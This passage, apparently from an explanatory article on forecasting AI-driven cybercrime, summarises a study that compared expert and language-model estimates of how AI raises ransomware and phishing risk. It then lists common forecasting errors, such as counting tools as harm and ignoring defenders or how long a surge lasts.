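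To estimate the gains, the researchers asked how each factor would change if AI could complete specific tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. A language model playing five different experts produced estimates for all nine scenarios. By these estimates, AI available in October 2025 raised the risk in seven scenarios, most of all in phishing. The estimated risk fell in the other two, partly because the language model's ranges were narrower than the baseline's, so those falls may not be real.

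The results depended heavily on the estimator. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results as forecasts. Their models are more useful for identifying which factor people disagree about. For ransomware, the models show larger increases in successful attacks on small firms than on large ones. Claims data for 2026 could soon confirm or contradict this.

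### Common errors

*Counting tools as harm.* The number of ARTEX consoles grew enormously in autumn 2026, but all five earlier kinds of kit also spread widely, including the three that defenders absorbed. Wide use is about as likely with a lasting rise in losses as without one, so its factor in the odds calculation is close to one, however many copies there are.

A forecast should account for defenders as well as attackers. If AI lets attackers make 50 per cent more attempts and defenders cut the success rate by a third, the number of successful attacks stays the same. Banks and police can also intervene after an attack succeeds. In 2025, IC3's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in the cases it handled, according to Security Point Break. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* expects AI to favour attackers at first but says investment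 could later give defenders the advantage, so a forecast for 2027 should not simply be extended to 2031.

Treating a surge as permanent can make a forecast too high. Suppose a firm normally handles 100 incidents a month and the number rises by 41 per cent, the median increase in October, to 141. The yearly total rises by 41 per cent if the surge lasts all year, but by only 14 per cent if it lasts four months.
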